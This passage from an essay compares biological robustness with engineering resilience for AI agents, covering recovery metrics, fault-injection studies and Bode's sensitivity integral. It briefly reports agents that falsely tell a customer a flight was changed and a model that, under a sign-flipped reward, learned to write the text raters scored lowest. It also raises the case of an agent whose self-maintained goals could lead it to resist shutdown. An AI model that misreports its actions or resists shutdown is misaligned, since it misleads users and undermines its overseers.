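share lost = (B − L) / B

share of the loss regained = (F − L) / (B − L)

A score that falls from 80 to 50 and returns to 74 loses 37.5% of its original value (30/80) and then regains 80% of that loss (24/30). A score that falls from 80 to 79 and returns to 79.8 also regains 80% of its loss, so the results should include the original, lowest and recovered scores as well as the percentages.

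Neither formula includes time, and the first two systems below have identical results on both. Each row gives the average score in successive ten-minute periods after a fault, starting from a baseline of 80. The last column gives the area between the curve and the baseline, calculated by adding up the points lost in each period and multiplying by ten minutes.

| System | 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–60 | Area lost |
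|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick recovery | 50 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 600 |
| Slow recovery | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 74 | 1,560 |
| Shallow fall | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 600 |

The slow system stays at its lowest score for 50 minutes and the quick one for 10. If recovery means returning to 90% of the baseline, a score of 72, these are also their recovery times. Engineers should choose the recovery threshold before the test and measure recovery time from the start of the fault. Measuring from the alarm would leave out detection time, making a system that detects faults slowly appear to recover faster than it does.

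*Quantitative evaluation of consecutive resilience cycles in stock market performance* (2019) traces the use of this area in engineering to the "resilience triangle" that Bruneau and colleagues proposed in 2003. The area can't replace the other measures, because very different recoveries can have the same area, as *6G Resilience* (2025) also notes. Here the quick recovery and the shallow fall both have an area of 600. If the service is useless below 60, the shallow fall is clearly better for the first ten minutes. But the system with the shallow fall never gets back to 72, so it would lose more over a longer period.

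Single tasks don't produce a curve, so Zhu and colleagues measure wasted effort. If an agent could have finished in 4 calls after the fault but took 10, its recovery cost is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. If the task fails, the recovery cost is 1.

### Tool faults and reworded instructions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times.

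They then repeated the tasks with faults, injecting one into each tool call with a probability of 0.2. The fault-robustness ratio compares the results:

R = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when faults are injected has a ratio of 0.9. The ratio measures only the relative change in accuracy, so an agent that gets 20% right with and without faults scores a perfect 1.

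Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and nearly as well on GAIA. Scores varied much more when Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. This had little effect on most leading models on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few possible actions, so a slight misreading does little damage, whereas on the open web it can lead the agent to start the wrong search. Some of the drop may also have occurred because a few rewordings changed the task. GPT-4o wrote them, and the procedure the paper describes removes only formatting debris and very short texts.

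Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score is the average of robustness, consistency and how well an agent predicts its own success. They leave safety out because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, the score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily. Consistency was one of the weak points. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1, but one that succeeds in three scores only 0.04.

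The high scores on tool faults probably owe a lot to a mild dose. About 90% of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors, which announce themselves and usually don't recur on the next call. In the published pseudocode, the fault-injection software also retries each failed call up to three times before the agent sees anything, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiments ran as written, the share of calls that ended in a visible fault was

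0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

An agent that made ten calls would then encounter a fault in about 19% of its runs. Even if it failed all of those runs, its ratio would still be about 0.81.

Iannillo and colleagues got a very different result with mostly permanent faults. Across two open-weight models and three kinds of agent software, the average score for completing a task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a ratio of 0.40. The model with 120 billion weights did not keep a larger share of its score than the one with 20 billion, although the data can't rule out a modest difference. So two robustness ratios are comparable only if they were measured under the same faults.

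Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that their faults omit changes such as a new version of a tool. They also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and another might have given quite different results. Iannillo and colleagues' data support that concern, since the software that lost least kept almost a point more than the others, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Rabanser and colleagues also turned off random sampling where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use.

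A low score doesn't reveal why an agent failed. Suppose a tool reports that it has changed a customer's flight when it hasn't. One agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed, then looks up the booking. Another looks up the booking first, sees the old flight, and still tells the customer that it has been changed. The first agent needs a rule to check before answering, but that rule wouldn't help the second, which already checks. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 runs in which an agent relied on false information and saw evidence against it at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those runs.

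### What a borrowed idea adds

Fault injection can also show whether a design benefits from its biologically inspired mechanism. The test involves describing the mechanism without biological terms, comparing it with the best ordinary method given the same resources, and removing it while leaving the rest of the design unchanged.

Researchers in optimisation, who write programs that search for good solutions, have learned the value of describing methods plainly. Their field has hundreds of methods named after animals and other natural things. Lones (2019), in *Mitigating Metaphors*, redescribed the most cited ones in ordinary terms because their borrowed vocabulary made them hard to understand and compare. Some turned out to be old methods under new names. *Salp Swarm Optimization* (2021) recounts a proof that harmony search, named after musicians improvising, is a special case of an existing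 family of methods. *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics* (2026) found that versions of a flock-inspired algorithm and a firefly-inspired one behaved almost identically. *A History of Metaheuristics* (2017) argues that a metaphor can inspire a design but can't justify it.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) is a good case for the other two parts. Its "self-healing" software classifies each error, looks up a remedy for that class, limits the number of attempts and checks the result. None of these steps is specifically biological, but the design could still be good.

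In tests on 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools, the recovery method completed 94.0% of tasks when allowed one recovery attempt, while plain retrying completed 85.3%. However, the recovery method used more calls with the same number of attempts, 3.13 per task compared with 2.15. When allowed a second attempt, plain retrying completed 93.8%.

Removing only the checker left success at 99.3% and cut the calls from 3.30 to 2.30, so the checker added calls without improving success when faults produced error messages. Removing only the classifier lowered success to 95.7%. In the main experiment, plain retrying used about as many calls (2.24) as the version without the checker but completed 94.5% of tasks, which suggests that matching the remedy to the error helps even when the number of calls is about the same.

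The checker's value reversed when faults were silent. The software completed every task with it but only 82.4% without it, slightly fewer than plain retrying did. However, none of the rival methods had a checker, and an engineer could easily add one to a retry loop. Suresh Babu and Agrawal also wrote both the faults and the remedies, and they acknowledge that the two may fit each other too well. When they tested three methods with a live model on 15 tasks, all three completed every task, so the test was too easy to separate them.

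A weak baseline can make any new method look good, and an elaborate method can perform worse than a simple one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) cites a test in which an agent that reflected on its mistakes handled combined stresses less well than a simpler agent.

Suppose a team builds an agent with an immune-inspired fault detector and tests three versions at equal cost on faults that its designers haven't seen. These invented scores show three possible outcomes.

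| Version | Detector does nothing | Any good detector would do | Immune-inspired detector adds something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Detector removed | 74 | 62 | 62 |
| Ordinary detector in its place | 74 | 74 | 66 |

Only the last column supports the idea borrowed from biology. Most ablations stop at the second row, so they can't show whether a useful part works because of the biological mechanism it is named after. The ablation of the Bio-Autonomic Framework didn't reach even the second row for its immune-inspired score.

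Even the first column needs careful interpretation, because another part may take over when the detector is missing, as backup heads do in a language model. The team would have to remove both parts together to check for this.

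## Where the comparison with living systems fails

Organisms and machines that resist some disturbances well are often more vulnerable to others. Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, call this "conservation of fragility" and illustrate it with a toy robot. Without a control system, the robot just rolls along. A control system lets it avoid obstacles, but a small bug in that system could make it steer into them.

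For feedback loops, the idea has an exact form, which the American engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

The incubator's integral controller, with a gain of 0.5, cancels a constant 10 degrees of warming from the room. If the warming instead alternates between 13 and 7 degrees, the incubator settles into being 4 degrees too warm at one step and 4 degrees too cold at the next. When it is too warm, the controller adds half the error, 2 degrees, to its cooling, but the extra cooling takes effect just as the warming drops to 7 degrees. Cooling fixed at 10 degrees would leave errors of only 3 degrees, so the controller makes the errors a third larger.

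Engineers describe this with the sensitivity S, the size of the error with the controller divided by its size without it. For the incubator,

S(z) = (z − 1) / (z − 0.5)

where z describes the rhythm of the disturbance. A constant disturbance has z = 1, which gives a sensitivity of 0. One that reverses at every step has z = −1, which gives 4/3. For other rhythms, z is the complex number e^(iω), where ω is 2π divided by the number of steps in a cycle. The table gives the size of S for three gains.

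| Length of the disturbance's cycle | Gain 0.1 | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 20 steps | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 8 steps | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| 4 steps | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| 2 steps | 1.05 | 1.33 | 2.50 |

Raising the gain suppresses slow disturbances more but amplifies the fastest ones more. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. Bode's integral makes the trade-off exact:

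∫ ln |S(e^(iω))| dω = 0, over all ω from 0 to 2π

In other words, the geometric mean of the sensitivity over all frequencies is 1, at any gain for which the loop is stable.

*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) proves the version for systems that run in steps, as the incubator does. The system has to be linear (doubling the disturbance doubles the response), follow rules that don't change over time, and settle when the controller is running. If it would run away without a controller, the integral is greater than zero. In the paper's magnetic levitation example, one kind of deviation would grow by 22% per step without control, so the geometric mean of the sensitivity is 1.22 and amplification outweighs suppression.

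The result also requires a delay of at least one step between a reading and the correction. The incubator's proportional controller had no delay, so with a gain of 4 it cut every disturbance to a fifth and amplified none. Muramatsu (2025), in *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, gives the extra term that the formula needs for loops without delay. He uses a similar formula to explain a controller that cancels nearly repeating disturbances over a wide band without amplifying the rest, if the engineer chooses its settings well. For systems that change continuously, Frazzoli (2011), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral*, makes a similar exception for loops whose response falls off slowly at high frequencies. Csete and Doyle mention only exceptions that make matters worse, so they overstate how general the law is, though almost every real loop has some delay.

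The benefits of feedback can easily outweigh this drawback. The temperature of a real room rarely changes direction at every step, so amplifying changes that do does little harm. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* describes a similar trade-off in the tissue that replaces smell-sensing neurons. Feedback there makes the number of neurons less sensitive to how fast cells grow and die, but more sensitive to the strength of the feedback.

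### The trade-off in a cell and in an AI system

Integral control has the same weakness in cells as in the incubator. *Systems Biology* describes a signalling system that ignores constant stimuli but responds more strongly to some periodic ones.

Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, studied a more important case. Glycolysis is the process by which cells break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. When ATP is plentiful, it slows an early enzyme in the process. If h is the strength of this feedback, a lasting change in demand shifts the ATP level by

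shift in ATP = change in demand / (h − 1)

A 10% rise in demand therefore lowers ATP by about 10% when h is 2 and by 5% when h is 3, though the level fluctuates more before it settles. When h is 4, the formula predicts a drop of only 3.3%, but in one version of the model the ATP level keeps oscillating.

The trade-off is particularly severe in glycolysis because it uses two molecules of ATP before it makes four. When ATP runs short, speeding up glycolysis lowers ATP further at first. The cell can avoid the oscillations by making more of a later enzyme or by adding a second feedback loop, but both use resources. Biologists had studied these oscillations since the 1960s without agreeing on their purpose. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the oscillations have no direct purpose and are a side effect of keeping ATP steady with few resources.

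A similar problem could arise in a language model divided into experts. Hou and Yurtsever's controller reacts to the load in the previous batch. In their test, the text switched from books to code only once, and integral control handles that kind of lasting change well. If batches alternated between books and code, the controller would move tokens away from the busiest code experts just as the books arrived. At a low gain this would probably do little harm, since the table gives an amplification of 5% for a gain of 0.1, although that figure is only a guide because routers aren't linear. Engineers can avoid the problem by mixing both kinds of text in every batch.

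A control system can also fail outright, which is a separate problem from Bode's integral. Csete and Doyle describe primary biliary cirrhosis, in which a few misdirected immune cells attack the bile ducts. Toxic bile acids build up, the liver fails, blood stops clotting properly, and eventually almost any organ can fail. Something comparable happened at OpenAI when a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward while Ziegler's group was training a model on human preferences. Without any reward, the model would have stayed as it was. Instead, it learned to write fluent text of the kind raters had been told to score lowest.

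Nobody has proved that every kind of robustness involves a trade-off. Kitano (2007), in *Towards a theory of biological robustness*, wrote that the subject still lacked a unified mathematical foundation. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation*, modelled five common feedback circuits in cells and found trade-offs in only two. In a gene that represses itself, for example, the settings that best protect its output from changes in one parameter leave it more sensitive to changes in another. In the other three circuits, the same settings minimised both sensitivities. Those three circuits are not necessarily robust, however. One of them, a gene that activates itself, still amplified every change in the strength of its feedback.

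### Evolution can afford to lose individuals

A cod lays millions of eggs, and the species persists if about two of them grow up to replace their parents. A biological design can therefore succeed even when almost all the offspring die, but each person who uses a machine needs it to work.

This difference weakens one of Robertson and Bond's main arguments. They describe living things as layers in which every part that can't copy itself belongs to something that can. For example, cells can reproduce even though the structures inside them can't, and organisms can reproduce even though their organs can't. But human reproduction creates a new person, which doesn't help a patient whose heart has failed.

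An engineer who borrows the principle therefore has to decide which losses are acceptable. A company with a thousand interchangeable servers can let some fail, as a body lets cells die, but it can't accept the same losses among driverless cars carrying passengers. Engineers can use evolution's method without its deaths by running it in simulation. The six-legged robot that learned to limp relied on a map of gaits built from simulated trials, in which falls did no damage.

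Robertson and Bond say the evidence that biology's lessons are optimal is simply how resilient organisms are. This evidence is weak because living organisms are the survivors, and most species that ever lived are extinct. Natural selection also handles slow changes better than sudden ones, as Robertson and Bond acknowledge, but an AI system may face a new kind of attack within days of its release.

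### Whom the regulation serves

When food runs out, some bacteria turn into dormant spores that can survive for years. This form of regulation works well for the bacterium, but a hospital computer system that shut down whenever demand was high would protect its hardware and harm patients.

The body protects the brain and heart first because the organism can't live without them. Engineers can also protect some functions first, but users have to set the order, and the shop's list of priorities didn't include keeping the agent running for its own sake.

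In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) consider autonomy fundamental to intelligence and want machines to have it, as organisms do. This includes goals that a system maintains for itself. They acknowledge that greater autonomy raises ethical questions, but it also creates a reliability problem. An agent that maintains its own goals may keep pursuing them after its users want something else, and a goal of self-preservation gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

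### Identical copies

Sexual reproduction creates offspring that differ from one another, so a new virus rarely kills them all. Copies of one AI model have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses.

Suppose a new attack works on 5% of possible designs, and a company runs 1,000 agents. If each agent has an independently chosen design, about 50 will fail. If all of them are copies of one model, there is a 95% chance that none will fail and a 5% chance that all will. The average is 50 failures in both cases, but only identical copies have a realistic chance of all failing at once and taking down the whole service. Buying models from several companies gives less protection than this calculation suggests, because different models make many of the same errors.

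Copying also makes repair much easier. Engineers can pause a failed agent, give a second copy the same input and examine both. Once they have a fix, they can install it in all 1,000 agents on the same day. A person who recovers from an infection can't give their immunity to everyone else. Quick repair may matter more than variety for a service that can tolerate a short outage, but a service that has to keep running needs at least one backup with a different design.

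### Material that rebuilds itself

Cells age, mutate and die, and the body keeps replacing many of them. Pezzulo and Levin argue that this unreliability is a source of robustness. An embryo may have imperfect parts or develop in conditions its ancestors didn't face, so fixed instructions wouldn't be enough. Evolution has therefore favoured processes that can reach the same result in different ways.

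Pezzulo and Levin give two impressive examples. A cross-section of a newt's kidney tubule normally contains 8 to 10 cells. When researchers gave newts extra sets of chromosomes, the cells grew larger, and fewer of them formed each tubule. When the cells were enormous, a single one bent around itself to form the tube. In another experiment, flatworms exposed to barium lost their heads and then grew new ones that worked despite the barium. Pezzulo and Levin say the worms did this by changing the activity of only a handful of genes, although their ancestors had never encountered this stress.

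A deployed language model can't do anything like this because its weights are fixed. Pezzulo and Levin point out that engineers use error correction and layers of software to hide faulty parts from the rest of a machine, so the higher levels never have to cope with them. Garg and Beck's experiment gives the argument some support, because their network tolerated far more corruption in its input after training on corrupted input. But it was tested on the kind of corruption it had been trained on, whereas the newts coped with a change that was new to them.

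Fixed weights have the important advantage that test results stay valid. A model that passes its tests on Monday has the same weights on Friday. If it rebuilt itself continuously, every change could introduce a fault, and engineers would have to keep repeating the tests. Self-directed parts can also stop cooperating. Pezzulo and Levin describe cancer as cells returning to the goals of single-celled life, and say that robots avoid an equivalent largely because their parts have little autonomy.

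Pezzulo and Levin argue from examples and report no experiment. Their examples show that organisms made of unreliable parts can be very adaptable, but not that the unreliability made them so. They also disclose that Levin's laboratory receives funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to work in bio-inspired AI. To test whether unreliable parts cause adaptability, engineers could train one group of networks with parts that fail at random and another with parts that always work, then damage both in a way that neither encountered in training. Dropout already makes parts fail at random during training, so the test would be easy to run.

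### Defending a harmful set point

Homeostasis keeps a quantity steady, but not necessarily at a healthy level. Pressure sensors in the large arteries normally cause the heart to slow when blood pressure rises. If the pressure stays high for days, the sensors adapt, and the reflex begins to maintain the higher level. When a drug then widens the blood vessels, the heart can speed up and the kidneys can retain more salt and water, which raises the pressure again. Doctors often prescribe a second drug to counter this.

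A machine that learns what is normal from recent data can make a similar mistake. Suppose the shop sends refund decisions to staff when a week's refunds reach twice the average of the previous four weeks. A fault that increases refunds by 5% a week will never trigger the rule, because each week's total is only about 13% above that average. After a year, refunds will be more than 12 times their original level.

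A fixed limit that only people can change would catch this fault, but it would also raise false alarms if the shop's business really grew. Engineers can read a machine's set point and enter a new one, which doctors can't do with the set point for blood pressure.

### Biology and control theory as guides

Robertson and Bond conclude from organisms that designers should avoid single points of failure, use standard parts, and keep the knowledge and tools for repair close to where damage occurs. Nearly every cell carries the organism's complete DNA, and many cells can copy themselves using materials from the blood. But a broken machine may need a part from another continent and a specialist to fit it. Robertson and Bond blame this partly on commercial pressure, since large plants are cheaper for their size and an outage may cost the owner much less than it costs the customers. The same concern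 applies to a shop that depends on one company's AI model and can't repair or replace it.

The body itself doesn't follow all these principles. Robertson and Bond describe most organs as single points of failure, and every organ depends on the same blood supply.

They also observe that organisms almost never keep a spare system idle. Billions of cells share an organ's work instead, so losing a few makes little difference. Whether engineers should do the same depends on the cost. Robertson and Bond cite a rule that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.66. Ten plants, each with a tenth of the capacity, would then cost

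10 × 0.1^0.66 = 2.2

times as much as one large plant. A large plant and an identical spare would cost only twice as much as one. Rented servers, however, cost roughly in proportion to their number, so sharing work among many small ones makes more sense in computing than in heavy industry.

The case for control theory is strongest where engineers can write down a system's equations. In the 1920s, the amplifiers on long telephone lines drifted so much that somebody had to adjust them every hour. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, solved the problem by feeding part of the output back to oppose the input. Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, gives the steady output for an input of 1:

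output = A / (1 + Aβ)

Here A is the amplifier's own gain and β is the fraction of the output that returns to the input. If β is 0.1 and A falls from 100,000 to 50,000, the output falls only from 9.999 to 9.998, but raising β by 10% lowers the output by 9%. An engineer can therefore tell from the formula that the resistors that set β have to be precise. These are much easier to make accurately than a high-gain amplifier.

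Khammash shows that a gene that represses itself follows nearly the same equations. In his example, a 10% change in the rate of gene expression shifts the protein level by about 2%, compared with 10% without feedback. The level is much more sensitive to how sharply the repression sets in, which normally varies little. Engineers don't need this biology to hold a measurable quantity steady, and Black didn't need it to build his amplifier.

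Control theory's guarantees hold only when its equations accurately describe the system, and nobody has equations for how an agent will respond to every misleading web page. Dependability engineers can still impose a firm limit on refunds, but a limit covers only the harm that somebody anticipated. Pezzulo and Levin's approach is most appealing for unanticipated faults, although it offers only examples of organisms that coped with such faults and doesn't guarantee that a machine will.

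Csete and Doyle suggest a more modest use for the comparison. *E. coli* has about 4,000 genes, but biologists have classified fewer than 300 as essential in the laboratory. Removing nearly all of a Boeing 777's roughly 150,000 subsystem modules would leave its lift and cruising speed in a wind tunnel roughly the same. Csete and Doyle think much of the extra complexity in both systems helps them cope with conditions outside the laboratory. If an engineer removes an agent's safeguards and its benchmark score stays the same, the benchmark may not include the conditions in which the safeguards are needed.
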